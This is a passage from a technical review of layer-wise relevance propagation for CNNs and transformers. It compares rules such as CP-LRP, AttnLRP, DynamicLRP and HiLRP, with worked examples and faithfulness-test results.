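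Much of this gain seems to come from the rounding. Removing the rounding from a variant that scored 0.510 lowered the combined score to 0.376, almost the same as Grad-CAM's. The treatment of the skip connections made less difference. Sending no relevance along the unchanged skip connections gave a score of 0.510, dividing it equally between the branches gave 0.517, and the absolute-value split gave 0.545.

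Rounding can only erase differences between pixels, so it can't add information about the network. It may help because pixels with tied scores are added to the image in connected groups, which a classifier can recognize more easily than scattered dots. Rounding also breaks conservation. Otsuki and colleagues checked on 100 images that the relevances added up to the predicted probability at three depths of the network, but that check can only apply to the scores before rounding. Any split whose shares add up to one, including the equal split, would pass it.

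A skip connection that rescales its input is a linear layer, so LRP-0 applies to it and still equals gradient × input. They write that the original LRP cannot be applied directly to such connections, but the earlier LRP's poor results are more likely due to noise or to how the software handled the blocks.

Later measurements in the supplement to Binder and colleagues' work on value bounds also suggest that amplification is harmful in these networks. The team ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-T. Faithfulness fell when beta was too high or gamma too low, and both settings let relevance grow more from layer to layer. The test doesn't isolate the skip connections, because the convolutions also amplify relevance.

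### Rules for single operations

Software for LRP usually assigns rules to modules, such as a convolution or a whole attention block. Zennit, a widely used library, therefore needs instructions for merging or splitting the modules of each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which instead assigns rules to individual operations, such as additions, multiplications and convolutions. It works on the computation graph, the record of operations that software like PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients.

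The graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. For example, it doesn't store a and b for the addition a + b, because the gradient doesn't depend on their values, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that has stored its values. It recomputes a and b from those values, divides the relevance, and sends the shares down the paths it has already searched.

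With rules for 47 types of operation and no model-specific code, the program covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including ResNet-50, language models and speech models. This is useful in practice, but it shows only that nearly every operation has a rule.

Lee and Millan Arias say that conservation of relevance follows from the design, but they do not report measuring it. Their rule for linear layers also lets biases absorb relevance, so the inputs' scores alone may not add up to the output.

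They measured faithfulness with the same kind of two-way deletion test as the single-cell study, but deleted pixels. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, Zennit's LRP scored 1.69, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 1.50. DynamicLRP's lead came entirely from deleting the pixels ranked least relevant. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, the output fell faster with Zennit than with DynamicLRP, and fastest with SmoothGrad. VGG-16 in its basic form has neither skip connections nor batch normalization, so this result doesn't show how well DynamicLRP handles them.

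DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on an image transformer, which is unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias chose DynamicLRP's rules to behave like AttnLRP's. On questions about short texts, the most relevant word or word fragment was inside the model's predicted answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. These models answer by marking a passage in the text, so relevance that follows the skip connections would tend to end up in that passage anyway.

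Working with single operations doesn't remove the dependence on how a function is written. DynamicLRP divides relevance at additions by absolute value, and the result depends on the order of the additions. Take 3, −2 and 1, which add up to 2:

| Order of addition | Share of 3 | Share of −2 | Share of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3 − 2) + 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 + (−2 + 1) | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| LRP-0, either order | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

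If 3 and −2 are added first, they sum to 1, so the other input, 1, gets half of the relevance. A residual network contains a long chain of such additions. You et al. show that reordering the multiplications in attention causes a similar problem.

Two people who run DynamicLRP with the same settings on the same graph get the same scores, without having to agree on how to group the modules. But the graph represents only one way of computing the function, so an equivalent program can still get different scores.

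### Checks for a convolutional network

Before interpreting a heatmap, a user should switch the network to evaluation mode, so that batch normalization uses its stored constants. In training mode, the output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch, and the merging formulas don't apply.

The most informative check is to run LRP-0 in every layer, with a negligible epsilon, and compare the scores with gradient × input computed by ordinary automatic differentiation. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs, max-pooling, batch normalization and skip connections, the two should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, the implementation has probably left out a bias, skipped a normalization or mishandled an addition. The check is also useful before using a composite, because a composite has no such reference value and the same mistake would go unnoticed.

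If the software merges layers, the merged network should give the same outputs as the original, which the user can check on a few images. The user can then apply the intended rules to both networks and compare the heatmaps. A large difference means that at least one heatmap is wrong, but similar heatmaps can both be wrong. In the batch normalization example, the gamma rule's two scores for the first input differed by only 0.2, though both were wrong by about 3.

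At each skip connection, the user should check whether the software divides relevance by signed values, by absolute values or equally. It also helps to record the ratio of the sum of the branches' absolute values to the absolute value of their sum. Where this ratio is far above 1, the branches nearly cancel, so a signed split will produce large scores of opposite sign and an absolute-value split will hide the cancellation. Neither heatmap then reliably shows what individual pixels contributed, so the user should directly measure the effect of removing the regions in question.

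## Attention, softmax and layer normalization in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add branches together through skip connections. They also multiply activations by one another and divide them by quantities computed from the same input. LRP's basic rules don't cover this multiplication or division. The two main extensions, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, handle the division in the same way but the multiplication differently.

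### What an attention layer computes

A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image) as a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Three linear layers compute a query, a key and a value for each token. To update token j, the attention layer multiplies j's query with the key of every token i, which gives one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

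zⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d, aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₘ exp(zⱼₘ), oⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢvᵢ

Here d is the dimension of each key vector. The queries and keys determine which tokens the layer takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes.

Transformers also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMS normalization, only divides. Unlike batch normalization, both use statistics of the current input, so one can't merge them into a neighbouring linear layer.

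### Why conservation fails

Suppose that multiplying all inputs of a function by t multiplies its output by tᵏ. A theorem of Euler's then gives the sum of the gradient × input scores:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1, so the scores add up to the output. For a product of two inputs, k is 2, so the scores add up to twice the output. For a normalization, k is 0 because doubling every input doesn't change the output, so the scores add up to zero.

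LRP-0 has the same problem with products. One can treat the values as inputs and the attention weights as ordinary weights, or the other way round, and each calculation distributes the full relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that using both doubles the total relevance.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed the rules now known as CP-LRP. These rules avoid the problem by holding the attention weights fixed, which makes the output a linear function of the values. AttnLRP instead propagates relevance through both the attention weights and the values.

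| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | All relevance to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | No relevance | Gradient × input; a constant term absorbs the rest |
| Query times key | No relevance | Half to each |
| Normalization | Denominator held fixed | The same |

### Products and the order of multiplication

For the product of a weight and a value, AttnLRP first divides the relevance of the output among the terms of the sum, as LRP-0 does, and then halves each term's share:

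R(aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (aⱼᵢvᵢₚ / 2oⱼₚ) · R(oⱼₚ)

The index p runs over the components of the output. The rule for vᵢₚ has the same fraction but sums over j. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value. With a zero baseline, a product of N factors is zero unless all of them are present, so each factor gets 1/N of the output.

This argument applies only to a single product. When a network computes x₁x₂x₃ in two steps, each step can divide its relevance correctly while the combined result is wrong. You et al. use the input (2, 3, 4), whose output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to x₁x₂, which then splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂.

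| Score at (2, 3, 4) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splits, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| One three-way split | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley value and integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The equal splits therefore violate implementation invariance, which requires that inputs get the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function. As in the running example, conservation also prevents the scores from matching those from leave-one-out.

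Always holding the left factor fixed, as CP-LRP does with the attention weights, gives the same scores for both groupings, (0, 0, 24), but these scores match none of the definitions.

You et al. also tested the effect on a trained network. They used linear attention, which has no softmax, so the network can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values. With shared weights, the two versions compute the same function. The network classified 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy, and the two versions' AttnLRP scores on these images had an average correlation of 0.79.

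The difference comes from the rule itself. In the first version, half of the relevance reaches the pixels through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. In the second, half goes through the queries and a quarter each through the keys and values. A pixel that affects the output mainly through the values therefore receives less relevance under the second grouping.

Neither version's scores agreed with leave-one-out (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave both versions the same scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. A three-way split would make AttnLRP independent of the grouping too, but in a linear-attention network without biases it would reproduce integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

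The correlations with leave-one-out need some caution because You et al. rescaled each set of scores to sum to 1 before comparing them. If one set has a negative sum, rescaling reverses the sign of every score in it, and so reverses the sign of the correlation. Their averages may therefore mix correlations of opposite sign.

In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so the network has to compute the weights first and the multiplications can be grouped in only one way. The experiment proves that the product rule depends on the implementation, but it doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are in standard transformers.

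### The softmax rule

AttnLRP expands the softmax around the actual logits, which amounts to gradient × input for this one operation. If Rᵢ is the relevance of weight i, the logit zᵢ receives

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (Rᵢ − aᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (1, 0) and (6, 5) both give the weights 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none.

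| Logits | Relevance of the logits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.27, 0) | 0.27 |
| (6, 5) | (1.61, −1.34) | 0.27 |

The same weights with the same relevance thus lead to very different scores for the logits. In both cases, about 73% of the relevance disappears. In general, the sum that reaches the logits is

Σᵢ Rᵢ · (zᵢ − z̄)

where z̄ is the average logit, weighted by attention. The sum is zero if all the logits are equal, and it can also be negative or larger in size than the original relevance. With logits (3, 0) and all the relevance on the second weight, a relevance of 1 turns into −2.86.

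You et al. describe the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally. This holds for the product rule, but it holds for the softmax rule only if the constant term of the expansion is counted as an additional input. Achtibat et al. count it and regard the relevance it absorbs as preserved. They argue that the softmax needs this term because its output is 1/N for each of N tokens even when every logit is zero. However, the sum of the tokens' scores does not include the relevance absorbed by this term.

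The difference in scores between the logits (1, 0) and (6, 5) does not always carry over to the tokens. If the query is 1 and the keys are x + 5, token inputs x of 1 and 0 give logits of 6 and 5. When the propagation rule includes the bias of 5 in its denominator, the first token receives a sixth of 1.61, or 0.27, and the second receives 0. These are the same scores as for the logits (1, 0). If the implementation leaves out the bias, or if the common 5 comes from the tokens themselves, the tokens receive the larger scores.

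Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can be worse. Earlier versions of LRP passed the relevance of each weight straight to its logit or spread the constant term evenly over the logits. Both can assign relevance to a logit of zero. If that logit is the sum of 2 and −2, the next rule divides by a number close to zero and produces enormous scores of opposite sign. Achtibat and colleagues tried both versions on LLaMa 2-7b, a 2023 language model. The relevances reached about 10¹⁵ in magnitude and the heatmaps looked like random noise, while the scores of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

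### What each rule leaves out

A layer with two tokens shows why the choice between the two methods matters. Let the values be 4 and 1 and the attention weights 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 3.19. Assume the query is constant and each logit depends only on its own token. Masking a token removes it from the softmax, so the other token receives all the attention. The Shapley value also requires an output for the layer with both tokens masked, which we set to 0.

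| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2.92 | 0.27 | 3.19 |
| AttnLRP, logits (1, 0) | 1.76 | 0.13 | 1.89 |
| AttnLRP, logits (6, 5) | 3.23 | −1.34 | 1.89 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.19 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
| Shapley value | 3.10 | 0.10 | 3.19 |

Masking token 2 raises the output from 3.19 to 4, because token 2 draws attention away from a token with a higher value. CP-LRP can't capture this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed. AttnLRP can, and it gives token 2 a negative score when the logits are 6 and 5, but a positive score when they are 1 and 0, even though masking has the same effects in both cases. The CP-LRP scores are closest to the Shapley values here, but neither method matches either definition.

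Achtibat and colleagues object to CP-LRP mainly because it leaves out how the network selects information. When a model answers a question about a text, a word in the question may matter mostly because its query directs attention to the answer. CP-LRP gives that word no relevance for this role. It also assigns no relevance to neurons inside the query and key layers, so researchers can't use it to study them.

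They illustrate the objection with LLaMa 2-7b and an article on Mount Everest. The model had to complete a sentence about the height an expedition reached in 1922. AttnLRP assigned the highest relevance to the correct number in the article. CP-LRP concentrated on the start-of-text marker and also highlighted apparently irrelevant words such as "attracts". The example only shows how plausible the explanations look, because the model may have relied on some of those words.

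In a separate demonstration on a smaller language model, Phi-1.5, AttnLRP identified one neuron associated with cold places and another associated with sweets. Turning off the first and strongly amplifying the second changed the model's statement about where ice bears live from the Arctic to a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but it doesn't verify the size of their relevance, because amplifying a neuron is a different intervention from removing it.

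You et al. suggest that the softmax rule adds two errors of its own. The first is that when all logits are equal, attention is uniform by default, and LRP may spread relevance evenly over tokens that carry no evidence. But the softmax rule passes on no relevance when the logits are all zero. The even spread comes from the values, which also receive relevance under CP-LRP. The second suggested error is that a linear approximation at the current logits misses the large effect of removing a token. This fits the example better, because the approximation gives opposite signs for token 2 depending on a constant that does not affect attention.

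### Layer normalization

CP-LRP and AttnLRP both treat the denominator of a normalization as a constant, so each activation passes its relevance only to the corresponding input. This omits the inputs' effect on the denominator. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). The first output, 0.6, depends on both inputs, but all its relevance goes to the first. RMS normalization differs from division by length only by a constant factor.

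| Score for the output 0.6 | Activation of 3 | Activation of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP and AttnLRP | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The second activation lowers the output by increasing the denominator. The constant-denominator rule conserves relevance but leaves out this effect. Gradient × input gives the effect the correct sign, but its relevances sum to zero. In a real transformer, the denominator depends on hundreds or thousands of activations, so a typical activation changes it much less.

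Ali and colleagues introduced the constant denominator as a practical solution, after showing that an expansion at the actual activations leaves nearly all the relevance with the constant term. Achtibat and colleagues derived the same rule from an expansion around zero, but this derivation adds little support, because the rule assigns both the linear and the constant term to the same activation, which then receives all the relevance whatever the slope is. For example, with a stabilizing constant of 10⁻⁶ under the square root, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the linear term for the activation of 3 is 3,000 and the constant term is −2,999.4.

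Normalization also distorts integrated gradients. The output stays at 0.6 along almost all of the line from zero to (3, 4), but the gradients near zero are huge. With the same stabilizing constant, integrated gradients gives (3.75, −3.15), and both scores grow in magnitude without limit as the constant shrinks. This could be one reason integrated gradients with a zero baseline often does badly on transformers, though the experiments below don't isolate this effect.

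### Relevance that belongs to a position

Attention by itself doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Many add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Suppose the token contributes 1 and the position contributes 3 to a neuron with a relevance of 4. LRP-0 then gives 1 to the token and 3 to the position. An explanation that reports only the token's share omits three quarters of the relevance.

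In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier versions of LRP for transformers overlook position encoding. They treat each input as a pair of a token and a position and derive rules for several kinds of position encoding. Rotary encoding needs its own rule because it rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so there is no separate term in a sum that could receive the position's relevance. They report better results than earlier methods on language and image tasks, including with LLaMA 3.

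Whether to add the position's share to the token's score depends on how contribution is defined. Masking a token removes its position too, so a comparison with leave-one-out should include both shares. Replacing a token with another leaves the position unchanged, so only the token's share should count.

### Deletion tests and leave-one-out scores

Most of the evidence for AttnLRP comes from deletion tests. Achtibat and colleagues used the same kind of two-way test as the single-cell study, with 3,200 images and 4,000 texts per dataset. The models they tested date from before 2024.

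| Method (higher is better) | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the image transformer, AttnLRP also used the gamma rule in the linear layers. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP's different treatment of attention added only 0.13. The gamma rule thus accounted for nearly all the difference. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in image transformers when efficiency matters. AttnLRP's advantage is clearer on the language models because both methods used the epsilon rule there.

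Another test measured how often the token assigned the most relevance was part of the annotated answer to a question. AttnLRP scored 94% and CP-LRP 91% on Flan-T5-XL, but on Mixtral 8x7b they scored 96% and 50%. Mixtral routes tokens through different subnetworks, using additional softmax functions and multiplications outside the attention layers. The larger gap on Mixtral may therefore have more to do with those operations than with attention.

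You et al. compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from 2018. They used versions trained to classify single sentences from film reviews (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB). For each text, they masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's score, and correlated these changes with each method's relevances. They also ran a two-way deletion test.

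| Method (higher is better) | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the value vectors. On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better on the deletion test. On IMDB, the two methods agreed with leave-one-out nearly equally, and CP-LRP did better on the deletion test. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated words, which could explain the smaller difference in agreement on IMDB.

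Even with the best of these correlations, 0.52, a linear function of the relevances would account for only about a quarter of the variation in leave-one-out scores within a typical sentence. On whole reviews, it would account for about 7%. CP-LRP approximates the leave-one-out scores better on SST, but neither method can replace measuring them directly.

The exact leave-one-out scores did worse on the deletion test than both versions of LRP. On IMDB, their result was less than half of CP-LRP's. Long reviews often repeat the same opinion, so removing one word changes little, but the deletion test removes words cumulatively. On IMDB, You and colleagues also deleted tokens in blocks of 16 but computed leave-one-out scores for single tokens. A good deletion result is therefore not evidence that scores approximate leave-one-out.

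### Which layers account for the difference

To locate the source of the disagreement, You and colleagues used CP-LRP in some attention layers and AttnLRP in the others.

| Layers that use CP-LRP | SST, correlation | IMDB, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

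The paper concludes that bypassing the softmax helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since changing layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32. The IMDB results don't fit as well. Changing the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, even though it improved the deletion score from 6.36 to 6.67, and the best correlation came from using CP-LRP in the early and middle layers only.

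In the SST deletion test, using CP-LRP in every layer except the first gave the best score, 0.98. Using it in the first layer too reduced the score to 0.79. This is consistent with You and colleagues' view that sending relevance through the attention weights can be useful in early layers. But the experiment included 33 combinations on each dataset, so some differences may be due to chance.

CP-LRP also makes two changes at once: it drops the relevance that would pass through the softmax, and it gives the values all the relevance instead of half. The second change matters because each attention layer has a skip connection around it, and halving the values' relevance reduces what other tokens receive relative to what the skip connection carries. Giving the values half the relevance and discarding the rest would separate the two effects. Without that control, the results show that CP-LRP as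 a whole agrees better with leave-one-out on SST, but not that the softmax rule alone is responsible.

You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a small linear-attention network, and that masking tokens can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. They identify failures but don't offer a corrected rule. They suggest treating a larger part of the attention layer as one operation, similar to merging batch normalization with a convolution. As the three-way product shows, this can remove the dependence on grouping but still leave scores far from leave-one-out.

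### Image transformers with several resolutions

*HiLRP* adapts LRP to image transformers that reduce the resolution of the image in stages. It sorts their operations into linear layers, products of activations, normalizations, and operations that only move activations around. It uses CP-LRP for attention, partly because the softmax rule of AttnLRP retained 0.29 of the relevance in an ablation, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. On the standard image transformer ViT-B, however, AttnLRP's most relevant pixel was on the labelled object in 78% of images, compared with 70% for HiLRP.

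AttnLRP has no rules for some of the operations in these networks, and software may use the ordinary gradient for those operations instead. *HiLRP* compares the results on five networks. The sum in the table is the total relevance of the pixels divided by the output, so exact conservation would give 1. "On object" is the share of images in which the most relevant pixel lies on the labelled object.

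| Network | AttnLRP, sum | AttnLRP, on object | HiLRP, sum | HiLRP, on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The sums of zero follow from Euler's theorem. If even one normalization that all the relevance must pass through uses the ordinary gradient, the scores below it add up to zero. The heatmap still has a highest point, so a test that only checks whether this point lies on the object won't detect the failure. HiLRP's software therefore stops if any normalization runs without its rule.

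*HiLRP* proves that individual operations conserve relevance, apart from biases and stabilizing constants, but on EfficientViT-B1 the pixels' relevance adds up to only 13% of the output. The paper attributes the loss to the gamma rule in the layers that first process the pixels. On EfficientViT-B2, the total rises sharply when gamma is close to zero, so conservation there depends on the value of gamma. HiLRP's heatmaps are more useful than heatmaps that sum to zero by construction, but a pixel's relevance isn't its share of the output.

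The most relevant evidence is a comparison with Shapley values, estimated for segments of 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Integrated gradients reached 0.19, 0.28 and 0.28 on the same models. Grad-CAM was about as good as HiLRP on Swin-T but reached only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, so it supports HiLRP as a whole but doesn't show that CP-LRP handles attention better than AttnLRP does.

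*HiLRP* also dismisses a common faithfulness measure, the correlation between the relevance of masked regions and the resulting change in output. The average correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 across 118 combinations of network and method, well within the standard deviation of 0.23 between individual images. But each average covers 100 images, so its standard error is only about 0.023, and some of the differences between methods may be real. The correlations are still too weak to be of much use.

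### Why the rankings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the measures treat size and order. Suppose the leave-one-out scores of four words are (10, 3, 2, 1). One method gives (4, 3, 2, 1), which has the right order but understates the first word. Another gives (10, 1, 2, 3), which matches the first word's score but reverses the order of the other three. Their correlations with the leave-one-out scores are 0.89 and 0.92, so the second method scores higher. In a deletion test on a model whose words contribute independently, the first method does better because only the order counts. A few tokens with very large scores can therefore largely determine a correlation while hardly affecting a deletion test.

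The task also matters. In short film reviews, words like "dull" carry much of the evidence, and this information passes through the values, so CP-LRP should lose little by holding the attention weights fixed. In question answering, the network has to find the right passage, so its answer depends more on the queries and keys. This would explain why CP-LRP did well on SST and why AttnLRP found the right number in the Everest article, but nobody has tested the explanation by varying only the role of attention. The single-cell study doesn't settle it either, because AttnLRP did better on its deletion test for two models and CP-LRP did better for the third.

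Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) chose a task with a clearer target in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They tested versions of LRP, including AttnLRP, on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, and compared them with ALTI-Logit, which also divides the output among the tokens. The task is to choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, and annotations mark the words that should determine the choice. A method does well if it gives those words high relevance. This is a reasonable check when the model solves the task as grammar requires. But it tests only where the relevance falls, so a method could pass even if its scores differ greatly from the effect of removing each word.

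## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests can show

Most published evidence that LRP is faithful comes from deletion tests. Other tests compare relevance with an answer researchers planted in the data, or with the effect of changing activations inside the network. A method can do well on any of these tests and still give scores that differ greatly from the inputs' contributions.

### Deletion and insertion curves

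A deletion test ranks the inputs by relevance, removes them step by step from the most relevant down, and runs the network on what remains. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. The two-way version repeats this with the least relevant inputs first, and now the output should stay high for as long as possible. For n inputs, the area between the two curves is

A = 1/(n + 1) · Σₖ [ f(k least relevant removed) − f(k most relevant removed) ]

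where k runs from 0 to n.

In the running example at (2, 1), LRP-0 ranks x₁ above x₂. Removing x₁ first takes the output from 4 to 1, and then removing x₂ takes it to 0. Removing x₂ first leaves the output at 4, and then removing x₁ takes it to 0. The three outputs average 1.67 in the first order and 2.67 in the second, so A, the difference, is 1. The opposite ranking would give −1.

An insertion test starts with every input removed and restores the most relevant ones first. If it uses the same replacement values as the deletion test, restoring the k most relevant inputs produces the same image as deleting the n − k least relevant ones, so the insertion curve is the least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards. In practice the replacements often differ. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a well-known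 deletion test that fills squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, and an insertion test that restores pixels onto a blurred copy of the image. Part of any difference between the results of two such tests comes from the replacement values.

An advantage of the two-way test is that it can cancel out the drop in output that occurs simply because masking makes the image look damaged. If this drop depends only on the number of masked pixels, both curves fall by the same extra amount at every step, and the difference between them doesn't change. The drop doesn't cancel if it depends on where the masked pixels are, for example because scattered holes lower the output more than one large hole does.

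### Inputs the network never saw

A half-masked photograph is usually unlike anything in the training data, and training does little to constrain a network's output on such an image. In the running example, suppose that x₁ was at least as large as x₂ in every training example. The network then computes 2x₁ on all of them, so a simpler network with y = 2x₁ fits the training data equally well. LRP-0 gives (4, 0) for both networks at (2, 1). But removing x₁ changes the input to (0, 1), where the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The area A is therefore 1 for the first network and 1.33 for the second, although the two networks and their relevance scores agree on the training data.

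The deletion test correctly measures what each network does at (0, 1), the same point that leave-one-out with a zero baseline uses. But the result depends partly on behaviour that no realistic input would trigger, which is a problem for a reader who wants to know how the network handles realistic inputs.

One remedy is to retrain the network on data with the highest-ranked inputs removed. Shanklin and colleagues mention ROAR, a 2019 test that does this. The masked inputs then resemble the training data, but the test measures a different network from the one that produced the heatmap. If two inputs carry the same information and the original network used only one, the retrained network can use the other. Accuracy then stays the same, so the heatmap appears wrong even though it is correct.

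### Order without size

Deletion and insertion tests use the scores only to rank the inputs, so any two heatmaps with the same ranking get the same result, however much their values differ.

Other criteria do use the values, such as infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. For relevance scores, the predicted change is the sum of the relevances of the removed inputs. In the running example, the output falls by 3 when x₁ is removed, by 0 when x₂ is removed, and by 4 when both are removed. The last column below shows the average squared error over these three removals.

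| Scores at (2, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Area A | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| z+ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6.33 |
| Arbitrary scores | 1000 | −996 | 1 | 662,008 |

The deletion test can't distinguish between any of these rows. That may be acceptable if a user only wants to know which pixels to look at first. But people also take a relevance of 3 out of 4 to mean that the input contributed three quarters of the output, and a deletion test provides no evidence for that.

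A third criterion, called faithfulness correlation, falls between the two. It removes random groups of inputs of a fixed size and correlates the drop in output for each group with the sum of that group's scores. The correlation depends on the relative sizes of the scores, but multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn these two weaknesses into two conditions. They call an attribution faithful for a given set of interventions if it meets both:

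- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the network's training included the altered inputs that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the network for them.

In the running example, with the same three removals, LRP-0 meets the condition only if the tolerance is at least 1, because it predicts a drop of 4 for removing x₁ and the actual drop is 3. The gamma rule with γ = 0.5 needs a tolerance of 0.5, the smallest possible for scores that add up to 4. Without the conservation requirement, the scores can be (3.33, 0.33), which reduces the largest error to one third. No pair of scores does better, because the effects of removing x₁ and x₂ separately don't add up to the effect of removing both.

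Validity depends on the network and its training, so no choice of LRP rule can provide it. Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, trained its own language model, Steerling-8B, to meet the definition. During training, a randomly chosen share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, was hidden, and the model learned to fill them in. A mask is therefore a familiar input to the model, indicating that nothing is known at that position. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the drop in the output when the mask replaces it, which is the leave-one-out score. This score automatically meets the agreement condition for single tokens because it is the measured effect, but the scores may not add up correctly for groups.

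At (2, 1), LRP-0 equals gradient × input and predicts the effect of removing x₂ exactly, because the removal stays within one linear region. Their argument that gradient methods fail on agreement, because a gradient describes tiny changes and people care about removals, is therefore too general. Still, the definition requires researchers to state the interventions and the tolerance. Most published tests of LRP omit both the tolerance and whether the network was trained on masked inputs.

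### Planted answers

Some researchers avoid masking by building a task in which they know where the evidence is, then checking whether relevance falls there. But knowing where the evidence is in the data does not establish that the network used it to solve the task.

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about geometric shapes, is the best-known test of LRP against a ground truth. The ground truth is the position of the objects a question concerns, so the z+ rule could score best even though its heatmaps hardly depended on which answer was being explained.

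The comparison of rules in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, where the epsilon and gamma rules did best, used synthetic graphs of 8 to 12 nodes with one number each. Most nodes held noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a chosen group held larger values, which were positive in one class and negative in the other. A separate experiment compared the epsilon rule with other methods by the share of absolute attribution that fell on the planted nodes:

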